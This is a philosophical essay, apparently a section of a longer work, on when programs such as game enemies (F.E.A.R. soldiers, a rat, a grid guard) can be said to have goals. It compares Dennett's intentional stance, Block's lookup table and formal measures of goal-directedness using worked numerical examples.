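To show that goals and actions are separate, Orkin gives the same two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy, to three characters. The soldier patrols a warehouse until it sees the player, then starts shooting. The assassin runs through the warehouse while invisible, sticks to a wall, and jumps down to attack with its fists. The rat patrols like the soldier but never attacks. None of its actions can kill anything, so the planner finds no plan for KillEnemy and the rat carries on with Patrol.

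The rat has the goal of killing the player in its code, but the goal has no effect on its behaviour. This lets us test whether storing the goal is enough for the rat to want to kill the player. The game studio Nordeus, though, says in an article on its engineering blog that giving a rat this goal obviously makes no sense, and that the example only shows that planning can fail.

Someone who thinks the rat does want to kill could point out that it has the same KillEnemy goal as the soldier. If a programmer gave the rat a lethal bite, it would attack the next player it saw, without any change to its goals. And as Tomasik pointed out, people have hopeless wishes too.

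But a person with a hopeless wish can at least talk about it, whereas KillEnemy only makes the rat's planner run a search that fails. A second rat with only Patrol on its list would behave identically in every situation, so by Dennett's definition either both rats want to kill the player or neither does. Since "it wants to patrol" already predicts everything they do, there is no reason to say that either wants anything more. Adding the bite makes a different program, so it shows only that the original rat has one of the parts it would need to have the goal.

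### Instructions called goals

Even when an item called a goal does affect behaviour, the name may be misleading. Orkin's paper describes a goal called Death, which makes a character fall in a suitable way after the player has shot it, for instance by slumping over the desk where it was working. One of the paper's diagrams gives Death a priority of 100, compared with 80 for Stunned and 8 for Work. Taken literally, these priorities would mean that the character wants to die far more than it wants to do its job.

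The word "goal" means even less in CryEngine, the software that the studio Crytek first developed for *Far Cry*. A "goal pipe" in CryEngine is a list of instructions for a character. The first example in *Behavior Scripts and Goal Pipes*, part of CryEngine's manual for developers, is a pipe called "just_shoot". Its two "goals" are to fire and to wait for one second. According to the manual, the wait is arguably unnecessary and is there so that the pipe has more than one goal. Another piece of code selects this pipe when the enemy sees the player. This is almost exactly the rule "see player, shoot player", with the shooting labelled as a goal.

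The manual then describes an attempt to make the enemy run for cover once and shoot from there. Instead, the enemy keeps running back behind cover and hardly shoots. A quirk in the code causes this behavior, which an onlooker might call cowardly. The enemy turns its back on the player as it runs, so it loses sight of him. When it looks round, the code registers a new sighting and sends it to cover again.

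Decades earlier, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage from *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who does this is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He says the researcher should instead call the part "G0034" and see if he can still convince anyone that it does what the old name implied. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Once "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073", the program no longer seems to know anything about happiness.

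If we rename everything in "just_shoot", we are left with one instruction followed by another, and no reason to call either a goal. Renaming everything in F.E.A.R.'s planner leaves much more evidence of a goal. If KillEnemy becomes G1 and TargetDead becomes G2, the planner will still look for actions that make G2 true, and will still put reloading before shooting. Someone reading the renamed code could discover that the soldier's actions all lead towards G2, and predict that the soldier would use any new action with that effect. But to learn that G2 has anything to do with death, they would have to look beyond the planner at how the rest of the game uses it.

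KillEnemy also meets the condition that Shoham's cooperative light switch failed, because it is useful in designing the program. Late in development, Monolith added flying drones. The team combined the flying actions of the game's ghosts with the soldiers' shooting actions and reused existing goals, creating a new enemy with very little work. Nobody had to specify when a drone should stop flying and start shooting. A stored goal isn't enough to justify ascribing a goal, as the rat and "just_shoot" show, but a stored goal that selects actions for their listed effects supports the ascription in a way that a label can't.

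### Funge's criterion

Funge (1999), in *AI for Games and Animation*, had already proposed a way to tell goal-directed characters from the rest that does not depend on what programmers call things. He concedes that in some sense a programmer defines all of a character's behaviour in advance, but in his view a goal-directed character can select actions "nondeterministically". He uses the word to mean that the character can revise its choices, not that it chooses at random. When such a character considers an action, it remembers the other actions it could have chosen. If it works out that the first won't lead to a desirable outcome, it can go back and consider another, until it finds a sequence that works or runs out of possibilities.

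In his example, a character named Dognap has a gun and the goal that another character, Jack, be dead. The possible futures form a tree in which each branch is an action and each fork is a situation, and Dognap searches it for a situation in which Jack is dead. The tree grows quickly. With ten possible actions at every step, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 sequences of four actions, so a character that plans is slower to respond, although it is easier to instruct.

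Funge contrasts this with a character that gets through a maze by following a rule to keep left. The character needn't know that it is in a maze or trying to get out, because someone else did all the thinking beforehand. By this criterion, the F.E.A.R. soldier is goal-directed, but the five-line enemy and the CryEngine enemy are not. A Doom monster comes a little closer than the five-line enemy, since it tries other directions when one is blocked. But it checks only whether it can take the next step, not where a series of steps would lead.

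The criterion is also a matter of degree. A programmer can limit a character to searching part of the tree, and Funge still counts its behaviour as goal-directed. The behaviour becomes predefined only when the character has no choices left.

The rat is a problem for Funge, because its planner searches for a way to kill the player and runs out of possibilities, which he allows a goal-directed character to do. His criterion therefore seems to give the rat the goal of killing, though the rat never acts on it. Funge was advising programmers on how to build characters, and searching among actions is a good description of one way to do so. But as an account of what a goal is, his criterion has the opposite fault to Dennett's, since it depends on how a program arrives at an action and not on whether the search affects what the program does.

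### Goals that nobody wrote down

Dennett has a well-known example of a program with an attitude that isn't stored anywhere in it. In a review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*, he reported that the designer of one chess program had told him a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no line of the rival program contained anything like "get the queen out early". The habit resulted from other parts of the program working together. For example, a program that gave itself points for each square its pieces could reach would tend to bring its queen out early, because the queen can reach the most squares.

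If the designer's remark was true, a goal doesn't have to be stored. Fodor, who required a matching structure inside, could reply that the program merely behaves as if it had the attitude. Dennett didn't require one, but he made clear in *Get Real* (1994) that he still counts what is inside as evidence. If someone has written "cigarettes" on a scrap of paper, that is evidence of what they are going to buy, and Dennett would give exactly the same weight to a shopping list that scientists found in the brain. KillEnemy would likewise be evidence that the soldier wants to kill the player, but a soldier without it could still have that goal.

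F.E.A.R. has no code for flanking, though its soldiers seem to flank the player. When the player's fire makes a soldier's cover useless, the soldier moves to other cover it has on record. If a wall is in the way, it takes a back route and comes out at the player's side. Two soldiers who each move to nearer cover may also arrive on either side of the player and seem to have planned a pincer attack.

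A player who thinks the soldiers want to flank him will watch his sides, and will often be right. But if the only free cover is straight ahead, a soldier will go there. "It moves to the nearest safe cover" is about as simple as "it wants to flank me" and predicts both cases. Saying that a chess program wants to get its queen out early is different, because the opponent has no equally simple description that predicts the program's moves better. So the lack of a stored goal doesn't rule out either ascription, but the flanking goal fails because the rule about cover predicts the soldiers' moves better.

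The soldiers' dialogue makes it harder to judge whether they have goals. When the last survivor of a squad says he needs reinforcements, players assume that the next soldiers they meet are the ones he called. The game has no mechanism for calling anyone, and it selects what the soldiers say after it has selected what they will do.

Orkin says that existing techniques could have produced any particular behaviour in the game without planning, but that the way all the behaviours combined had become unmanageable. Many people told him that the soldiers reminded them of the marines in *Half-Life*, which was seven years older. Players evidently couldn't tell from the soldiers' behaviour what kind of program controlled them. If so, an enemy with no stored goal could in principle behave exactly like one that has KillEnemy on its list, and we would have to say whether both want to kill the player.

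### Turning the planner into a table

We can build such an enemy by hand if the planner is small. In the worked example, the soldier's plan depends on whether the target is dead, whether the target is close, and whether the soldier's weapon is loaded. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. We can run the planner once for each situation and write down the first action of the plan, or Patrol if the target is dead.

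| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The target is dead (four situations). | Patrol |
| The target is alive and close (two situations). | AttackMelee |
| The target is alive and far away, and the weapon is loaded. | Attack |
| The target is alive and far away, and the weapon is empty. | Reload |

Then we remove the planner and have the soldier look up what to do in its situation after every action. It reloads, shoots and punches exactly when the planning soldier would, so the two have the same policy. But the second soldier is just a set of stimulus-response rules, with no stored goal, list of effects or search.

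Editing the two programs reveals the difference. When we delete Reload, the planning soldier runs up and hits the player, as before. The table still responds to an empty weapon with Reload, so the soldier that uses it stands there with an empty gun. Deleting an action changes the program, so this doesn't mean that their original policies differed. If soldiers could lose the ability to reload during the game, say because of an injured arm, that would be an input, and an equivalent table would need extra entries for it. One more yes-or-no condition brings the number of situations to 16, and each further condition doubles it. With 20 conditions there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations.

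### Block's machine

The American philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

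He then imagined a large team of programmers who write out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side says only sensible things. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them. If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine will respond sensibly to anything. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what kind of processing produces it.

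Block only denies that a machine can be intelligent if all it does is look up answers. In his view, a programmed machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, not merely display its programmers'. He also doesn't require a machine to work the way people do, since he would accept as intelligent Martians who behave as we do but think by different methods.

An obvious objection is that there isn't room for the table. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

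(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his target is a claim about what intelligence is. To refute it, he needs only a machine that is logically possible, even if nobody could ever build it.

Dennett gave more weight to the problem of size when he responded to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978. Block reports that Dennett wanted to amend the definition to require that an intelligent system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. The table fails this condition. A person's brain is small, so it must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. In practice, Dennett can still infer intelligence from behaviour, because nothing that could really exist would behave so well by such simple means. He later made a similar point with the enriched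 thermostat.

Block seems right to answer that the amendment gives him what he wanted, because a ban on explosive searches is a condition on what happens inside. Dennett's condition is weak, and he might say that it only tells us which systems to expect in the real world. But if the condition is part of the definition of intelligence, two systems with the same policy can differ in intelligence. Others have tried to answer Block without conceding this. According to its abstract, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

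The table's origin raises another difficulty. McDermott, who had warned about labels in 1976, replied to Block in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He estimates that a table organised as a branching tree would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. If people wrote these by imagining how somebody would respond in every conversation, the table would in effect record their thoughts. But if scientists one day wrote an ordinary program that models a human mind, someone could convert it into a table automatically, just as a programmer may convert a slow calculation into a list of stored results. McDermott argues that this table would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

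Block thinks a table's origin makes no difference to whether it is intelligent. He says in a footnote that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that clever people wrote, because what it does with its entries is equally simple.

### Which side the small table favours

The soldier's table covers only eight situations, so the objection that a table would be too big to fit in the universe doesn't apply. We made it by running the planner eight times and copying down the results. Dennett's point about size therefore can't distinguish the two soldiers. If only the policy matters, both want the player dead to the same degree.

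Dennett could accept this and add that the degree is very small. Four lines of a table predict everything that either soldier does, so "it wants the player dead" hardly saves us any effort. Bennett's unity condition leads to a similar answer, because it requires a variety of behaviour that only the goal unites, and the two soldiers show the same variety. As the number of conditions grows, the table becomes too long to use, and ascribing the goal becomes a better way to predict both soldiers. This position is consistent, but it implies that KillEnemy and the list of effects make no difference to whether the first soldier has a goal.

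That is hard to accept, because they affect what we can say about the soldier. The planning soldier's code contains a reason for reloading, since a loaded weapon is a precondition of Attack and Attack is supposed to kill the target. We can also predict from the code that if a programmer adds a grenade that can kill, the soldier will use it whenever the planner ranks that plan best. The table pairs an empty weapon with reloading but contains no reason for it, and a grenade will make no difference until someone writes a new entry. So the small table favours Block's general claim that inner organisation matters as well as behaviour, at least for anyone who wants a goal to explain what a program does as well as predict it.

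The table soldier may still have a goal of some kind. Block was writing about intelligence, and many people who would deny that a lookup table can think would still say that a thermostat has a goal. The table responds to whether the target is dead, and it stops attacking when it is. McDermott's argument also applies, since this table was converted from a program that had the goal written into it.

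The conversion can lose information about goals, as the rat shows. Suppose we make a table for the rat with both Patrol and KillEnemy, and another for a rat with only Patrol. Both tables will list patrolling for every situation, so nobody could tell from them which rat had KillEnemy. But if a programmer then gives each of the original rats a deadly bite, only the rat with KillEnemy will attack the player.

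## A guard on a grid and mathematical tests for goals

Someone can find a goal in a table of responses even if nobody copied the table from a planner. We can see how easily by using a table small enough to list every alternative. Suppose a guard has two inputs, a player in view or nobody in view, and two actions, shoot or hold. If the guard has no memory, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible deterministic rules, which always give the same action for the same input. One is the rule of the five-line enemy, which shoots when the player is visible. A perverse one holds fire while the player is in view and shoots only when nobody is there.

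### A goal for every rule

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the perverse guard's rule serves some goal better than any other rule could, although hardly anyone would say that the guard wants the player dead.

They ascribe a goal and a set of beliefs together as a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that receives the system's actions and sends back its inputs. At each step a success may occur, but the system isn't told whether it has. A policy is optimal for such a world if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. The imaginary world represents what the system supposedly believes, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

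McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The proof uses an imaginary world designed around the policy, in which any departure from the policy leads to "doom", a condition in which success never occurs again.

For the perverse guard, we can imagine a world in which a fair coin decides in every frame whether a player is in view. If the guard responds as the perverse rule requires, it has a 1 in 10 chance of success in that frame. If it ever responds differently, it is doomed. A guard that follows the perverse rule for ever will succeed sooner or later. A guard that always shoots is doomed the first time a player appears, so its chance of success P satisfies

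P = ½ × (1/10 + 9/10 × P), which gives P = 1/11.

| Rule | Player in view | Nobody in view | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shoot | Hold | 0 |
| Always shoot | Shoot | Shoot | 1/11 |
| Never shoot | Hold | Hold | 1/11 |
| Perverse | Hold | Shoot | 1 |

A more complicated rule with a memory can't match the perverse one either, because wherever it departs from the perverse rule, there is some chance that it hasn't yet succeeded, in which case it never will. The companion paper proves that any world which singles out one policy must never let the system's inputs confirm that it has succeeded, because its later actions would then make no difference. Every input must also be possible, since a response to an input that never occurs wouldn't affect success.

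The theorem does not cover a guard that tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, at least one of which must do as well as the mixture. This exempts fewer enemies than one might expect, since even a zombieman's apparently random shots depend on a fixed list of numbers.

Some less artificial worlds also suit the perverse guard. Suppose it wants to hit the player and save bullets, and believes that someone has wired its eye backwards, so that an empty view means a player is there. A rational guard would then follow exactly the perverse rule.

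Dennett's procedure would exclude both interpretations, because it ties beliefs to a system's experience, and nothing in the guard's experience suggests doom or a faulty eye. The theorem holds because McGregor and colleagues drop that restriction and consider every set of beliefs consistent with the behaviour. Their framework determines which ascriptions are permissible but not which are more natural or useful, and they call this a crucial missing component. They doubt that it will often help to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes any other action would fail. They suspect that a better account would have to consider the limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

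The goal of avoiding doom, like the desire Dennett invented for the lectern, yields no predictions of its own, because we have to write down the guard's whole rule before we can describe the doomed world. Preferring the shortest explanation may solve this problem.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested that remedy on a slightly different problem. They assume an observer knows the world and a person's policy perfectly, and wants to work out what the person values. The policy results from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a decision method, which turns the scores into behaviour. The observer can't see either one and, because people are not fully rational, has to infer both from the policy.

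Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because we can always choose a decision method that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. At least five combinations of reward function and decision method fit the guard with the ordinary rule.

| What the guard values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Hitting the player without wasting bullets | It takes the best action. |
| Missing the player and wasting bullets | It takes the worst action. |
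| Following its rule | It takes the best action. |
| Breaking its rule | It takes the worst action. |
| Nothing | It follows its rule regardless. |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of such combinations by the length of the shortest program that can write each one out. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, one on the values and one on the method, so their lengths differ by a few bits at most. Anyone who has a combination can calculate the policy from it, so no combination can be much shorter than the policy. The last three rows add almost nothing to the policy's length, so they are about as short as any combination can be. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that writes any chosen combination as a single symbol.

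They argue that a sensible account of a human being will be much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone who prefers the shortest account would therefore reject the sensible one. They give arguments for this part but present it as a conjecture.

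The result is less troubling for a guard than for a person. A guard with two responses has no biases to list, and the last row of the table is the view that it has a rule and no goal, which many people would accept. But simplicity still doesn't favor the view that the guard is a competent killer over the view that it is an incompetent protector, though nobody takes the second view seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as a likely goal or a roughly rational choice, which they have not learned from observation alone. Dennett's first step, treating the thing as a rational agent, is such an assumption.

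### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Someone who accepts that assumption can still ask whether a goal describes behaviour more briefly than the alternatives do. Tomasik proposes that the intentional stance is justified if

(length of the model) + (length of the data, given the model) < (length of the raw data).

He gives the example of a moose that wanders until it finds a river and drinks. If we treat the moose only as a physical object, it could go almost anywhere, so recording its path takes many bits. If we assume that it wants to drink and knows where the nearest river is, we need far fewer bits, because we only have to record how its path differs from the one we expected.

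He offers the idea tentatively, noting that the result may depend on how we encode the model and the data. He also notes that a complete map of the connections in the moose's brain might predict its behaviour over the years so precisely that it gave a shorter total than any model that gives the moose a desire.

The guard shows how serious the last doubt is. Recording whether it shot in each of 1,000 frames takes 1,000 bits. If we know what was in view, we can replace that record with one short sentence, "it wants to hit the player without wasting bullets," so the guard passes the test. But we can also replace the record with the guard's rule, which takes only two bits, one for each input.

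Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare a goal directly with a mechanism. A "device", in their terms, is a system that we describe by what it does in response to each input, and an "agent" is one that we describe by what it is trying to achieve. An observer starts with even odds between the two, watches the system, and calculates

P(agent) = G / (G + D).

Here G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals on the observer's list, and D is the same average over all the devices. In the most general version, a description n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose one rule and one goal predict the guard's behaviour equally well, but the goal takes three more bits to describe. Ignoring other descriptions, G is then an eighth of D, and the probability that the guard is an agent is 1/9. The goal of avoiding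 doom also gets a low weight, because its description has to contain the rule.

By this measure, Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. They contrast it with a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism would take an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short. So the intentional stance can suit a system that only reacts.

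They tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the cell ahead and to its own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, so with four possible moves there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or about 280 trillion. There were only four possible goals for an agent, one for each balloon, and an agent could sometimes make mistakes.

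When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36. For a triangle running in circles, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable, and it was also clearly more probable for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues admit that an onlooker might be tempted to say this last triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think the temptation fades once someone states the rule.

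In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to a different one. An observer who assumed that goals never change saw it as a device, while one who allowed for occasional changes saw it as an agent. Likewise, if the Doom monster's goal is to reach its current target, turning on an ally is only slight evidence against its having that goal, as long as such changes of target are rare.

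The verdicts depend heavily on what the observer puts on the lists. "Run in circles" wasn't among the four goals, and if it had been, the test would have been much more likely to classify the circling triangle as an agent. The experiment also added no penalty for the calculation that works out the best route to a balloon. Orseau and colleagues note that with a universal programming language, one can always describe an agent as a device that contains this calculation. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the program that does the calculation. They suggest that an observer could also count computing time, which would increase the penalty on such devices. They don't claim to have removed the observer from the question, and in their subtitle they call the result a relative definition of agency.

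### One room, with and without a wall

The cost of the calculation matters in even the simplest chase. Put a guard in an empty room of 10 by 10 cells, with the player standing still in one of them. The guard can step north, south, east or west. It takes two bits to specify one of four moves, so a table with a move for each of the other 99 cells needs

99 × 2 = 198 bits.

Naming the player's cell as the guard's target takes only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, but we also need a planner to turn the target into moves. The target doesn't determine every move, because in 81 of the cells two different steps lead equally directly to the player. We can break these ties with a short instruction, such as to move east or west before north or south.

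Suppose that the planner is 500 characters long, at 8 bits each, which makes 4,000 bits. For a single position of the player, the table is then far shorter. Each further position adds another 198 bits to the table but only 6.6 to the list of targets, so the planner pays for itself after

4,000 / (198 − 6.6) ≈ 21 positions.

A goal therefore seems to describe the guard better than a table does once the player has stood in enough places. But the table isn't the only mechanical description available. In an open room, the following rule produces the same moves:

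```
if the player is further east or further west:
    step that way
otherwise:
    step north or south, towards the player
```

Like the planner, the rule needs the player's position, but it is shorter than any program that searches for a route. Nobody could tell from the guard's moves in this room which of the two was controlling it, no matter how long they watched or where the player stood.

A thin wall now separates the fifth and sixth columns, with a gap only in the northernmost row. The player stands in the eighth column and the guard in the third, both in the third row from the south. A guard with a planner and a map walks to the gap and back down the other side, which takes 19 steps. A guard with the rule takes two steps east and then pushes against the wall. Of the 50 cells west of the wall, it could get through only by starting from one of the five in the northernmost row. The two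 guards behave differently only when an obstacle requires a detour, as do William James's lovers and iron filings.

A programmer can easily remove even this difference by adding "if a wall blocks the way, step north". The rule will again produce the same moves as the planner, for very few extra bits. To tell them apart, we then have to move the gap. With the guard still in the third row, the amended rule gets it through eight of the ten possible gaps, but leaves it stuck in the north if the gap is in one of the two southernmost rows. The planner gets it through all ten once it has the new map. The programmer could amend the rule again, but with enough different walls the list of amendments would become longer than a planner. So one detour is weak evidence that a guard has the goal of reaching the player, and successful detours around many walls that nobody prepared it for are much better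 evidence.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes two objections to comparing lengths. First, when a system makes a single choice between two actions, as the guard does, its policy is already so short that no goal can shorten it. Second, the comparison considers only what the system does, so it could attribute the goal of stopping water to a rock that just happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

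One proposal defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

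0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

against 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Either change reverses the two figures, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left once it has found out. Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments in a diagram that has a node for each event and another for the mechanism behind it. An arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule shows that the rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. From enough experiments, their algorithm works out which parts of the diagram are decisions and what those decisions are for.

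This test can tell the two guards apart even in the open room. If someone reverses the controls, so that "north" moves the guard south, the guard with the short rule will walk away from a player to the north. A planner with a corrected list of effects will choose "south" and reach the player. Similarly, the five-line enemy would keep shooting if its bullets healed the player, so it isn't an agent on this definition.

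Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't change its behavior in response, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They regard this as an insight, since much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that creates it. By the same argument, a training procedure can be an agent when the finished network isn't. The maze agent that went to an empty corner would generally fail the test once its training had stopped, despite its skill in new mazes.

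For a game enemy, the creation process includes the studio. The programmers would no doubt fix the guard if its bullets began to heal players, but they would also fix it if the bullets became so deadly that players gave up. So by this test too, the combined system of guard and studio aims at an enjoyable fight rather than the player's death.

The test can be hard to apply because a system can adapt to a change only if it has information about it, and it isn't obvious what counts as giving a program information. Correcting the list of effects that a F.E.A.R. soldier uses seems to count, while rewriting the guard's only line seems more like replacing the guard. Many cases fall in between. For example, a new entry in the table that does the same as the soldier's planner could be described as new information or as a change to the program itself.

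Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a machine's internal states rather than at how it was created. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) They ask whether we can match each state to a belief, expressed as a set of probabilities, so that inputs change the beliefs as the laws of probability require and every action is the best one given the current belief and some goal. The beliefs can be false as long as they are consistent.

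The guard passes this test easily. We can interpret the state it enters after seeing a player as certainty that a player is there, and the state it enters after seeing nobody as certainty that nobody is. If its goal is to hit players without wasting bullets, its actions are the best ones. The perverse guard also passes if we reverse the goal. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one possible notion of an agent. We can use it to check whether an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent, but not whether we gain anything by adopting that interpretation.

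### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's criterion of predictive success into a number. They need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, and they don't want to assume that everyone who has a goal pursues it perfectly. They therefore consider every level of success that is possible and, for each level, take the policy that is otherwise as random as it can be. For a single decision, such a policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

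e^(β × expected value of the action),

where β stands for skill. A system with β = 0 acts at random, and a very large β means that it almost always takes the best action. The score of a policy is then the highest value, over all β, of

the average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)].

The score shows how much better the goal predicts the actions than a blind guess would. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithm is −0.50. The average for a blind guess between two directions is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

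Suppose the player is in view half the time and every shot at a visible player hits. We can then score the guard's four rules in the same way. One candidate goal is to hit the player. Another is to hit the player without wasting bullets, where each wasted bullet subtracts as much from the score as a hit adds.

| Rule | Score for hitting the player | Score for hitting without waste |
|---|---|---|
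| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Always shoot | 0.35 | 0 |
| Never shoot | 0.35 | 0 |
| Perverse | 0.35 | 0.69 |

All four rules get the same score for the goal of hitting the player. When nobody is in view, shooting and holding serve that goal equally well, so half of each guard's behaviour can't be predicted from it. When a player is in view, two of the guards always do the best thing for the goal and the other two always do the worst, yet both pairs get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, reasoning that a system which consistently does its worst is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that consistently does its best. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. The perverse guard would then score −0.35 and −0.69, and the incompetent protector would no longer look like a killer.

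Sensibly, the measure gives the same score when all the values are doubled, and it gives a system zero for any outcome the system can't affect. A zombieman that fires at an invulnerable player scores zero for the goal of killing him while the invulnerability lasts. But a person who had never heard of the invulnerability item would also score zero, despite certainly trying to kill the player, because the score depends on what actions bring about and not on what someone believes they will. Taylor's example of the missing matches raised the same difficulty.

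In the open room, the score also can't distinguish the guard with the planner from the guard with the short rule, because they make the same moves. Suppose we treat each step as a separate decision whose goal is to get one cell closer to the player. In 18 of the 99 cells only one step is best, which gives log 4 ≈ 1.39, and in the other 81 there are two, which gives log 2 ≈ 0.69. Both guards score the average, 0.82. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanism. A high score on the first measure therefore shows that the goal predicts the guard well, but not that it predicts better than "step towards the player" does.

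When nobody knows which goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer search a whole class of goals for the one that predicts best. The result then depends on how large the class is. If it includes the goal of doing exactly what the rule specifies, all four guards score 0.69, and the theorem about doom applies again.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It also criticises attempts to find goals inside a system, arguing that it is unclear what counts as a goal. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

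The guard's scores support part of that conclusion. Somebody has to choose the candidate goals, and the guard that always shoots scores 0.35 or 0 depending on whether the goal penalizes using bullets. But two observers who agree on the goal, the possible actions and how often a player appears will calculate the same score, whatever they think of the guard. In that limited sense, the score has the objectivity that Dennett claimed for the success of the intentional stance.
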